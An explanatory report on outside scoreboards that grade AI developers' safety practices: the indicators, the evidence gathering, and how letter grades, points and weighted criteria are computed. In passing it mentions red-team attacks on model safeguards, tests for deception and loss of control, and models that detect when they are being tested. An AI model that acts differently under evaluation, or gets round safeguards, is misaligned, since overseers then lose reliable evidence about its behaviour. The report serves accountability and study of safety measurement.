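# Scoreboards of safety indicators for AI developers

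## What a safety scoreboard is and who publishes one

A safety scoreboard is a published comparison of AI developers, scored by an outside group on a set of safety indicators. A developer here is a company that builds general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. An indicator is an observable item that stands in for some part of a company's safety performance, such as whether outside experts tested a model before its release. Nobody can observe safety as a whole, so the publisher picks a list of indicators, gathers evidence on each and turns the evidence into grades, percentages or points. Publishers call the result an index, a scorecard, a tracker or a rating. One prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In July 2026 the index's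 reviewers ranked Anthropic first among nine developers with a C+ and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of document that the developers write themselves. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Companies began to publish frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. A system card, also called a model card, is published with a particular model and reports its abilities, tests and safeguards.

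### Why outsiders do the scoring

Much of this work is voluntary. The European Union and California have begun to write safety frameworks into law, but developers still decide most of what their frameworks contain and how hard they test. The work also happens inside the company. Customers choosing between two models cannot watch it, and governments see little beyond what the company publishes or hands over. The Future of Life Institute, for example, says it cannot assess how much a developer spends on protecting its model weights (the files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) because companies rarely disclose it. Employees see more, but job candidates do not. Of the nine developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a policy for staff who want to report a danger.

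Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that a lack of transparency hurts policymakers, who need the information to design rules, and consumers, who need it to understand a model's limits or seek redress for harm. There is also reason to score companies as well as their products. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that most measurement in AI focuses on what models can do, although companies make the core decisions.

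Comparing developers is also useful because once one commits to a measure, its rivals can no longer easily call it impractical. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve frameworks and found a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the twelve on each point would score 51%, so a good part of the shortfall is in things that some competitor has already put in writing.

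A scoreboard is weaker than an audit, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as outside evaluation and verification with deep, secure access to non-public information. Scoreboard publishers mostly lack such access. They use what companies have chosen to release, plus survey answers, press reports and sometimes their own tests.

### One indicator, from evidence to grade

The Future of Life Institute's indicator "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing" covers whether a company lets outsiders test a model before its public release and how independent those outsiders are: who employs them, whether they choose their own methods, what access they have, and whether they may publish their findings. The reasoning is that a company's own testers may overlook or under-report risks.

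The institute's staff gathered evidence on each developer's flagship model up to 3 June 2026. They read system cards and other public material, and emailed the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. OpenAI's entry is for GPT-5.5, whose outside testers included Apollo Research (which looks for deceptive behaviour), SecureBio (biological risks), Irregular (cybersecurity) and the American and British governments' AI testing bodies. The longest continuous access lasted two to three weeks, and testers with the highest level of access could use a version of the model without its usual safety training and filters. OpenAI offers to pay its testers, though some decline, and has the final say over which of their findings go into the system card. It also disclosed that the outside tests finished after the model was already in broad use inside the company.

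Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered in the survey that it had commissioned no such testing. The staff found no public mention of such testing for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, which could mean that none took place or that nobody announced it.

All this went into a grading sheet, along with the evidence on five other indicators in a domain called Risk Assessment. Seven experts read the sheets, each grading the domains closest to their own field. For Risk Assessment, the reviewers weighed the six indicators as they saw fit, and each gave every company one letter grade. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades into a domain grade, and the domain grades into an overall grade. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in Risk Assessment. Z.ai, which admitted it had no outside testers, got an F, as did the three companies that had said nothing.

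Outside testing therefore never receives a published score of its own. Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's C+ how much the long list of testers raised the grade or how much the late timing lowered it, and the individual reviewers' grades are confidential. But the grading sheets are public, and they contain much more information about outside testing than the letter grade does.

### The main scoreboards

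In one of the earlier attempts, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, scored companies against 42 practices from a document called "Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety". They hoped the comparison would encourage a "race to the top". No company met more than 82% of the practices.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the oldest scoreboard to have appeared in more than one edition. A team from Stanford and other universities first published it in October 2023, and the latest edition listed on its web page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2025), dates from December 2025. It scores disclosure, so a company earns a point for publishing how much energy it used to train a model, regardless of the amount. SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, rates only safety frameworks, using 65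 criteria that it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Zach Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch on his own, without funding or affiliation, and announced it in April 2024 in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). He rebuilt it a year later, but wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He has not maintained it since September 2025.

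In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranked four models by how much it would cost an attacker to get past their safeguards. FAR.AI's own staff had tested the safeguards by trying to break them.

| Scoreboard | Publisher | First edition | Latest edition | What it covers | Form of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | November 2024 | July 2026 | Nine developers' safety practices, on 37 indicators | Letter grades |
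| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford CRFM and partners | October 2023 | December 2025 | What 13 developers disclose, on 100 indicators | Points out of 100 |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | October 2024 | July 2026 | Published safety frameworks | Percentages |
| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | April 2024 | September 2025 (unmaintained since) | Developers' safety practices | Percentages |
| AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI | July 2026 | July 2026 | How well four models' safeguards resist attack | Estimated cost of an attack, in dollars |

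Some publications with similar names compare countries instead of developers, including the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) and, in its readiness indicators, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). A developer's conduct affects these comparisons only indirectly, if at all.

### Promises, disclosures and conduct

A score may describe what a company promises, what it discloses or what it does, and a company can do any one of these without the others. For example, a developer may promise outside testing in its safety framework and disclose the testers' names in a system card. Its conduct includes whether it gave those testers a suitable version of the model, enough time and the freedom to report bad news.

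Some companies' practices differ from what they put in writing. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. They also warn that a company with strong internal practices but thin documentation can score below a less careful rival that documents itself well. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but was actively enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company.

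The distinction also explains why scoreboards disagree. SaferAI's researchers gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the gap to what each publisher counts. They had scored explicit commitments, and Meta's framework was firmer on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other publishers also give credit for safety research and model cards. Both rankings could be right, but they will seem contradictory to a reader who takes both as measurements of "safety".

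SaferAI's ratings assess promises, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index assesses disclosures. FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closest to assessing conduct, since its staff attacked the models themselves, though they tested only one narrow area. The AI Safety Index uses a mixture of evidence. Its panel reads frameworks, notes who has signed which voluntary code, and looks at benchmark results and reported incidents. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, compared promises with conduct directly by checking whether the sixteen companies at Seoul had done what they pledged, which was largely to publish a document. Most had not met every part of the pledge.

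There is less evidence of companies' conduct than there appears to be, because much of it is what companies say about their own conduct. For example, OpenAI itself reported that its testers had between two and three weeks. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

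### The chain from indicator to lower risk

Scoreboards exist to reduce risk, and a higher score is only a means to that. Reducing risk this way takes several steps, any of which can fail. A publisher has to choose indicators, collect evidence, and compute and publish scores. Then somebody has to put pressure on the company, and the company has to respond in a way that makes its models or its conduct less dangerous.

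The choice of indicators can cause problems. SaferAI's criteria measure whether a framework describes a process, and a poor process can satisfy them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that scores well for defining a threshold of dangerous capability but sets the threshold too high to catch anything before release. Evidence can also become scarce. By Stanford CRFM's count, 74% of the companies that the Transparency Index team contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, and 30% agreed in 2025. The totals also depend on judgement, so researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published their spreadsheet to let readers enter different scores and see how the totals changed.

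Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) brought the July 2026 grades to a wide readership, but publicity puts pressure on a company only if customers, recruits, investors or governments act on a low grade. Even then, the pressure may only be enough to move companies to the middle of a ranking. Five members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the exact middle of the 2025 Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to earn an excellent one. Their explanation is plausible, but it is a guess based on five scores.

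A company that feels pressure from a scoreboard may respond only on paper. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessments, including their own, may lead companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. Even sincere improvements may not reduce risk. The same researchers suggest that better frameworks could substantially improve safety, but they state that this assumes better frameworks go with lower risk, which scores alone cannot test. Some risks also depend more on the worst performer than on the average. FAR.AI's researchers observe that an attacker refused by one model can try the next. A developer near the top of the table can therefore improve its safeguards without changing the attacker's best option.

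## Choosing indicators and collecting the evidence

### Four kinds of indicator

A publisher scoring safety must decide which parts of a company's work to look at. Structural indicators cover who holds power in the company, such as who may halt a release. Process indicators cover what staff do, such as whether they test a model for dangerous abilities. Output indicators cover the documents a company publishes, and outcome indicators cover results, such as incidents and scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks).

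Evidence about a company's structure is available early, because a company has a board and a charter before it trains any particular model. Outsiders can check some of this evidence in legal filings. Structure shows who would make a decision, but not what they would decide if a rival were about to release a stronger model. At OpenAI, for example, the company's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. Companies also write most of these rules themselves and can change them quietly. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, which legally committed it to a public purpose. It dropped that status in May 2024 but still claimed it in court a year later.

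Companies usually publish evidence about process with the system card, around the day of release. It shows whether anybody looked for a problem, and sometimes how hard they looked. The company controls nearly all of this evidence, since it picks the tests, runs them and writes up the results. Half-hearted testing can make a model look safer, because the testers will miss some of its abilities. The institute therefore has a separate indicator for elicitation, meaning the techniques that draw out everything a model can do, such as giving it tools or more computing time. A company's process can also change from one model to the next. Anthropic ran two human uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's ability to do something dangerous, for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7.

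Output is the easiest kind of evidence to improve, because a company can write a document whenever it likes. It is also easy to check, since anyone can see whether a document is public. But it mostly shows what the company is willing to say. For example, Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The programmer Simon Willison reported in 2025 that the published text leaves out the descriptions of the tools the model can use, and the institute found this was still true in 2026.

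Outcomes such as incidents are closest to the harm that scoreboards are supposed to reduce, and companies have the least control over them. But the evidence comes late, because somebody has to suffer harm before anyone can connect it to a model and report it. Newspapers were covering a wrongful-death claim against OpenAI by August 2025, but GPT-5.5, the model that the institute graded, came out in 2026. The number of incidents also depends on how widely a product is used. Benchmark results are quicker to get, and outsiders can run the tests. However, a company can train its models to do well on them, and some models detect when they are being tested.

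### The 37 indicators of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute wants its AI Safety Index to make companies' practices visible and comparable. It concentrated on indicators where it found meaningful differences between companies in the public evidence. This is sensible, but it favours what companies already disclose over undisclosed information that may matter more. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on serious incidents and military use.

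| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Main kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities; rewards for outsiders who find flaws | Process |
| Current Harms | 9 | Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark; military use | Outcome and process |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies risks; who is responsible for them | Output |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling future AI; published safety research | Output and process |
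| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure; quality of the whistleblowing policy | Structure |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publishing system prompts; signing the EU's code of practice | Output |

Five of the ten Information Sharing indicators credit a company for signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signing the Seoul commitments, filing a report under a voluntary G7 scheme, endorsing a statement against building superintelligence, and answering the institute's own survey.

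A developer can sign a commitment without keeping it. Mistral signed both the EU code and the Seoul commitments, but it has not published the safety framework that the Seoul signatories promised. Meta declined to sign the EU code but has published a framework. Meta finished fourth overall and Mistral last, so the reviewers evidently gave signatures little weight.

There is still a case for including signatures and survey answers. A signature gives outsiders a promise to hold the company to, and companies can use the EU code to show that they comply with binding law. The survey answers contain information that is hard to find elsewhere, though giving companies credit for answering the institute's own survey may look self-serving. OpenAI, for example, answered that it has no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body when a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable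 risk.

Risk Assessment and Current Harms come closest to measuring conduct. In Risk Assessment, the institute looks for tests that a company has carried out and disregards promises to test. But it learns about most of these tests from the company's own system cards. Only four of the 37 indicators, all in Current Harms, are scores on benchmarks that outside researchers designed.

Even those scores are hard to interpret. HELM Safety tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and avoids discrimination, among other things. Alibaba Cloud's model scored 0.98 out of 1, ahead of OpenAI's 0.97 and Anthropic's 0.96. Yet Alibaba got an F in Risk Assessment, where the institute's staff found no mention of tests for dangerous abilities. Both results could be right, because a model may refuse harmful requests reliably even though its developer never checked how much damage the model could do if somebody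 got past the refusals.

Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score of 0.00 on one of HELM Safety's five parts, a test of social bias that counts only exact matches. A score that low probably means the model answered in the wrong format. Its listed average, 0.87, is the average of the other four parts. Meta's Muse Spark has no result on any of the four benchmarks, so reviewers had to grade Meta on Current Harms using the other five indicators.

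Indicators also need precise definitions. The indicator for bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, is mainly about a model's behaviour, such as whether users can trick it into giving dangerous answers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new, universal method of defeating its safeguards. xAI pays up to $20,000 for security flaws in its software but excludes the behaviour of its models. Both companies would get the same score if the indicator recorded only whether a company has a bug bounty.

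At least once, the staff inferred what companies do from what the law requires. They recorded DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as labeling AI-generated text and images on the grounds that a Chinese national standard requires it and the government enforces the standard. This is reasonable evidence, though weaker than finding the labels. On another indicator, whether independent experts review a company's own safety tests, the staff entered "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. Identical entries cannot affect the ranking, but they reveal a gap across the industry.

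### From desk research to grading sheets

The institute selected companies partly from a public leaderboard of model capability as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It emailed its survey on 20 April. Sixteen questions concern whistleblowing, and the others cover outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams and plans. Most questions are multiple choice.

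Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Anthropic answered only two of the six questions on outside testing and referred the institute to its system cards.

The staff searched public material, including system cards, research papers, interviews and testimony. They preferred a company's own documents to reports by others. Journalists' investigations were useful for practices that companies had not disclosed.

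The institute also borrowed from other scoreboards. SaferAI supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. Agreement between the index and SaferAI's ratings of a company's framework is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be. The institute took its list of safety research from AI Lab Watch, whose version stopped in July 2025, and extended it to the end of May 2026. The extended list contains 46 publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and none from four of the other companies.

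The staff arranged everything in grading sheets, with a row or column for each company under each indicator. Each sheet explains what an indicator covers and why it matters, and summarises relevant laws in the EU, China and some American states. The institute sent the sheets and survey answers to the reviewers on 3 June, the day it stopped collecting evidence.

Some of the evidence was out of date when the grades came out in July. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 in June, but the index graded Opus 4.7. OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5. The evidence for a single company could also cover several models. xAI's entries describe Grok 4.1 for dangerous abilities, Grok 4.2 for protection against tampering and Grok 4.3 for benchmarks.

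### Outside testing at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both received a C+ in Risk Assessment, although their entries on testing by outsiders before release are very different. The reviewers had to judge much of this testing without knowing the facts.

For Opus 4.7, the staff identified one outside tester, the British government's AI Security Institute. It tested the model's hacking abilities and looked for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. For the misalignment tests, the testers could read the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They may publish their findings after Anthropic has reviewed them and possibly removed some material. Anthropic also wrote its own summary of the findings. The staff could not find out how long the testers had, whether they had financial ties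 to Anthropic, or whether they finished before Anthropic's employees began to use the model widely. Financial ties are less of a concern with a government body than with a private contractor.

Google DeepMind named three testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The testing covered cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The longest continuous access lasted two to three weeks. Testers used the model without the filters relevant to their field, and Google DeepMind says it did not log their questions or the model's answers. It pays its testers but says payment never depends on their conclusions. It publishes only its own high-level summary and has the final say over the wording. As with Anthropic, the staff could not establish whether the tests took place before the model was widely used inside the company.

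Google DeepMind had more named testers and covered more risks, while Anthropic's tester had more freedom to publish. A reviewer could reasonably prefer either arrangement. The comparison is uneven because Google DeepMind answered survey questions that Anthropic skipped. If Google DeepMind had skipped them too, its entry would have contained much less information about the same testing.

### What outsiders cannot see

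Some important practices leave almost no public evidence. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights, so the Future of Life Institute looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a poor substitute, because testing whether a model can hack into other people's systems doesn't show whether a thief could steal the model. In one grading sheet, the staff describe several companies' weights as "protected", meaning that the companies have not released them to the public, but a company could keep its weights private and still guard them badly.

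Companies also use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. A model might help with a company's own research or have access to its computer systems, so an untested model can be dangerous before any customer sees it. The institute's indicator for dangerous-capability tests covers only public releases because companies disclose too little about internal use. For example, the index graded Opus 4.7, which Anthropic's own documents show was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release without tight restrictions.

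The survey has three questions about internal use. OpenAI admitted that its outside tests came late, and the institute's report criticises it for leaving the earlier period of internal use largely unassessed. Meta answered that its outside tests came before internal use, although the report calls OpenAI the only company to disclose the timing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not say. Because disclosure is voluntary, a company with an embarrassing answer may skip the question next time.

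Safety culture is harder still to observe. The text of a policy may matter less than whether employees feel able to raise concerns and whether managers listen. The institute looks for lawsuits, press reports and public complaints by staff, but a company where everyone is afraid to speak may generate fewer public complaints than one where people argue openly. The institute concedes that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue culture.

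Developers decide how much access to give outside testers, as *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, and often let them only send questions and read the answers. Testers rarely if ever receive training data, access to the model's internal workings or even basic documentation of how the developer trained and deployed it. In January 2026 the paper said the same of chains of thought, but by June both OpenAI and Anthropic had shared them with some testers. A scoreboard's publisher often sees only the developer's summary of what the testers found.

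The institute admits that it must assume official reports are truthful. Z.ai, for instance, answered that it logs all internal use of its models, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and monitors suspicious outputs live, but it has published no plan for any of this. The answer may be accurate, but an invented one would have looked the same to the graders. The publisher has little chance of catching a false answer unless a whistleblower, journalist or court turns up something different.

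A low score can therefore mean that a company has poor safety practices or that it has said little about them. The institute acknowledges that it finds these difficult to tell apart. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found too little evidence on whistleblowing to evaluate them, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation. All three got an F in Governance & Accountability.

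Publishers have good reason to mark companies down for silence, because otherwise a company with something to hide would do best by publishing nothing. But the resulting score partly measures openness, and companies have different reasons for being quiet. The institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary safety commitments partly because their regulators expect different things and deal with companies through other channels. A reader who wants to know whether a company is dangerous, rather than secretive, has to check whether the grading sheets record bad practices or missing information.

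### Thresholds tied to safeguards

Many of these indicators record whether something exists, such as a policy or a test. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues draw on risk management in other hazardous industries to propose a more demanding kind of indicator, with a numerical threshold at which the company must act.

The method starts with a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk that society is willing to accept. In American aviation, the regulator requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the tolerance for AI as well, and that developers should write down their own until then.

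A developer cannot directly measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, so it measures two proxies. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, usually the model's score on a test of some dangerous ability. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often attempts to get past the model's refusals succeed or how secure its weights are. The developer then sets thresholds in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches one level, the control indicator must reach another. If the developer cannot make the safeguards strong enough, it must pause development until it can.

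In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, must maintain security level 3 to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. The security level measures how well the developer protects the model from theft. Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the Cybench score and the security level determines the third, so allowing a higher score under the same tolerance would require better security.

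The numbers are supposed to come from a model of how harm would happen. Experts break a scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each. For example, they might ask which hacking tasks an AI would have to be able to do to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points, and then use those tasks as the test. This links the score to real-world risk, which ordinary benchmarks usually don't do.

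Such pairs would help a scoreboard's publisher, because an outsider with two readings and two published thresholds could check whether a company had met its own standard without judging whether its policy sounded serious. Current frameworks fall far short of this. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and found that many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The AI Safety Index's reviewers noted that xAI has thresholds but no procedure that connects crossing one to a decision about release, so it has only half of the pair. Anthropic relied partly on the judgement of one senior official, its Responsible Scaling Officer, to conclude that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

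Campos and colleagues concede that linking a test score to a probability of harm is still hard with current techniques. A precise threshold based on a poor estimate could create false confidence. Tests can also become too easy as models improve. Opus 4.7 scored 96% on a 35-challenge version of Cybench, far above the 60% in the fictional example, and Anthropic says the latest models have nearly exhausted tests of this type. A developer would need harder tests to tell whether the next model was more dangerous. Because the developer would still be reporting its own results, Campos and colleagues also want independent third parties to vet the testing methods and run their own evaluations.

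## How evidence becomes a score

To turn evidence into a score, a publisher can ask experts for an overall judgement, award a point for each item a company can show, or grade many small criteria and weight them. All three methods involve judgement, and small choices in the arithmetic can change which company ranks first.

### Letter grades from a panel

The AI Safety Index relies on its seven reviewers' letter grades for each domain. The Future of Life Institute converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It then averages twice:

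Domain score = sum of the reviewers' grades ÷ number of reviewers who graded that domain

Overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

If four reviewers gave a company grades of B, C+, C+ and C in one domain, its domain score would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 4 = 2.4, which is a C+.

The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, but counting the domains equally tends to give more weight to indicators in smaller domains. Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten. If a reviewer weighted the indicators in each domain equally, each one in Existential Safety would make up 1/24 of the overall score and each one in Information Sharing 1/60. Monitoring models for misbehaviour inside the company would then count two and a half times as much as signing the EU's code of practice. That seems reasonable, but it results from how the institute grouped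 the indicators, not from any stated view of their importance.

The letters also hide some of the differences between companies' scores. Anthropic's six domain letters average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. All nine companies have a higher published score than their letters imply, so the institute evidently rounds each domain score down to a letter and uses the unrounded number in the overall average. OpenAI can therefore lead Risk Assessment, as the institute says it does, with the same C+ as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

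Rounding down matters most near a boundary. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 needed for a C+. The Future of Life Institute gave it 2.31 in the previous edition, so a fall of 0.03 lowered its grade from a C+ to a C, while Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and it kept its C. The institute lists OpenAI's grade as a C in the results table but a C+ in the text. xAI's score of 0.65 is just under the 0.7 needed for a D-, so it gets an F.

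Changing very few individual grades would change either company's overall letter grade. If every domain had four reviewers, each overall score would be based on 24 grades, and raising one of them from C to C+ would add 0.3 ÷ 24, or about 0.013. Two such changes would give OpenAI a C+. Two changes from F to D- would give xAI a passing grade, because that step is worth 0.7 and most of the others are worth 0.3. The order of the leading companies is less likely to change than their letter grades. Anthropic is 0.38 ahead of OpenAI, more than one step on the scale. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, at 0.88 and 0.87, are effectively tied.

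Averaging also lets a good grade in one domain make up for a bad one in another. Anthropic's B+ in Information Sharing offsets its D+ in Existential Safety, although publishing a system prompt does nothing to control a dangerous model. A publisher could instead cap each company's overall grade at its lowest domain grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would then both fall to D+, Google DeepMind would fall to D, and the other six companies would fail, whereas only three fail under the published method.

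There is a good case for such a cap when the concern is catastrophe, because a single serious gap may be enough to cause one. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for mitigating the risk of losing control "sensible but entirely inadequate", a criticism that the company's C+ does not convey. But the cap would also discard much of what the panel found. Meta and Mistral would both get an F, although Meta's average is four times Mistral's. The grades of the top four companies would depend entirely on Existential Safety, so one of them could improve in the other five domains without raising its grade. A milder cap, set one full letter above the weakest domain, would change only Meta's grade, from D+ to D. The institute would therefore have to decide both whether to have a cap and how much one weakness should count.

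### One point per disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index replaces grades with yes-or-no questions. It has 100 indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies:

Score = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀, where each x is 1 if the company discloses enough and 0 if it does not

The 2025 edition covered 13 companies, which required 1,300 scoring decisions. Two team members judged each one separately. According to Wan and colleagues, these reviewers agreed on 89.4% of the decisions, up from about 85% in the two earlier editions. They settled the other 138 by discussion.

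Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Companies averaged about 31 points at this stage, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. The actual scorers' agreement was roughly three-quarters of the way from 57% to 100%, which is respectable for questions that require judgement. Still, the scorers disagreed on nearly 11 decisions per company, and most companies finished between 26 and 46 points, so the discussions could easily have changed the order of companies ranked next to each other.

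The team then sent each company its provisional score and gave it a week to make a first response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. This exchange brings out information, which helps a publisher that wants more disclosure. But it also makes scores harder to compare, because a company with enough staff to handle the correspondence can score higher than an equally open company without them. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort considerably influences the scores.

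Under yes-or-no scoring, a company's score depends heavily on how much it has to disclose to earn each point. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". The 2025 edition requires a list of the capabilities the company specifically trained for in the later stages of development. The team relaxed some other requirements. A company that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, and it can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know. This is fair to the company, but a reader may see the point and find no energy figure.

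A company can also get a zero for information it disclosed if the scorers miss the document. Six companies submitted no report, so the team searched for their disclosures and had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found more relevant information than the team did on 13 indicators per company and less on eight, so either search alone would have missed a good deal. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so the team had to check everything it found.

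Counting every indicator as one point gives them equal weight, so topics with more indicators count for more. How a company acquires its training data accounts for 12 points, and the risks of its model account for five. Disclosing water use is worth as much as disclosing the level of risk at which the company would act. This is defensible for an index of general transparency, but anyone mainly interested in catastrophic risk should look at the individual indicators before the total.

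### Weighted criteria

To draw finer distinctions than yes or no, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria, giving each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. They define each level in words. For example, 25% means that a framework addresses the criterion partially, with limited information, and 50% means that it does so moderately, with important gaps. The higher of these two levels earns twice the credit, but the researchers concede that the line between them is not always sharp.

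The criteria belong to four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (which means putting safeguards in place and monitoring them), and governance. Within a dimension, the researchers weight the criteria by how much they think each one matters. The dimensions themselves count equally:

Dimension score = sum of (weight × score) over the criteria in that dimension

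Overall score = (identification + analysis + treatment + governance) ÷ 4

For a few criteria, a company can earn full credit by having outsiders verify its safeguards instead of proving their strength itself.

OpenAI's score for identifying risks, for example, is a weighted average of three scores. OpenAI scored 62.5% on covering known risks (weighted 40%), 0% on searching for unknown risks (weighted 20%), and 18.4% on modelling how harm would come about (weighted 40%). The weighted scores add up to 25 + 0 + 7.4 = 32.4, which the researchers report as 32%.

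Anthropic came first overall with (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34%, and OpenAI second with (32 + 28 + 38 + 35) ÷ 4 = 33%. Anthropic leads because of its governance score. Without that dimension, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. If the other three dimensions shared the remaining weight equally, Anthropic would lead only if governance made up more than about 19% of the total. SaferAI weights all four dimensions equally, which is a natural default, but nobody has shown that governance accounts for exactly 25% of a framework's effectiveness.

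A single criterion can matter nearly as much. Anthropic scored 100% for stating how often it will repeat its tests of a model, and OpenAI scored 0%. After weighting, that difference is worth 1.25 points, roughly Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. OpenAI could probably catch up by adding a sentence to its framework, even without testing more often.

Equal weights also don't give the dimensions equal influence over the ranking. Governance scores range from 7% to 49%, while scores for analysing risks range only from 5% to 28%, so governance does more to separate the companies. One researcher first scored governance, and another first scored the other three dimensions. Two more researchers then checked all the scores for consistency between companies. That check should have caught uneven treatment of one company, but it would be less likely to show that one scorer used more of the scale than the other.

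### The peer ceiling

The low scores raise an obvious objection, which is that SaferAI may be asking for the impossible. The researchers themselves call their benchmark aspirational, but they answer the objection with a figure they call the peer ceiling. For each criterion they take the best score that any of the 12 companies earned, and then combine these best scores using the normal weights:

Peer ceiling = sum of (weight × highest score any company earned) over all 65 criteria

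The result is 54%, three times the median company's 18%.

The 51% mentioned earlier comes from the summary by Stelling and colleagues, but 54% matches the definition. The two figures differ because of one dimension, the analysis of risks. In the detailed results, its ceiling is 39%, so the average is (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) ÷ 4 = 54%. The summary instead uses 28%, the highest score any one company earned for the whole dimension, which lowers the average to 51%.

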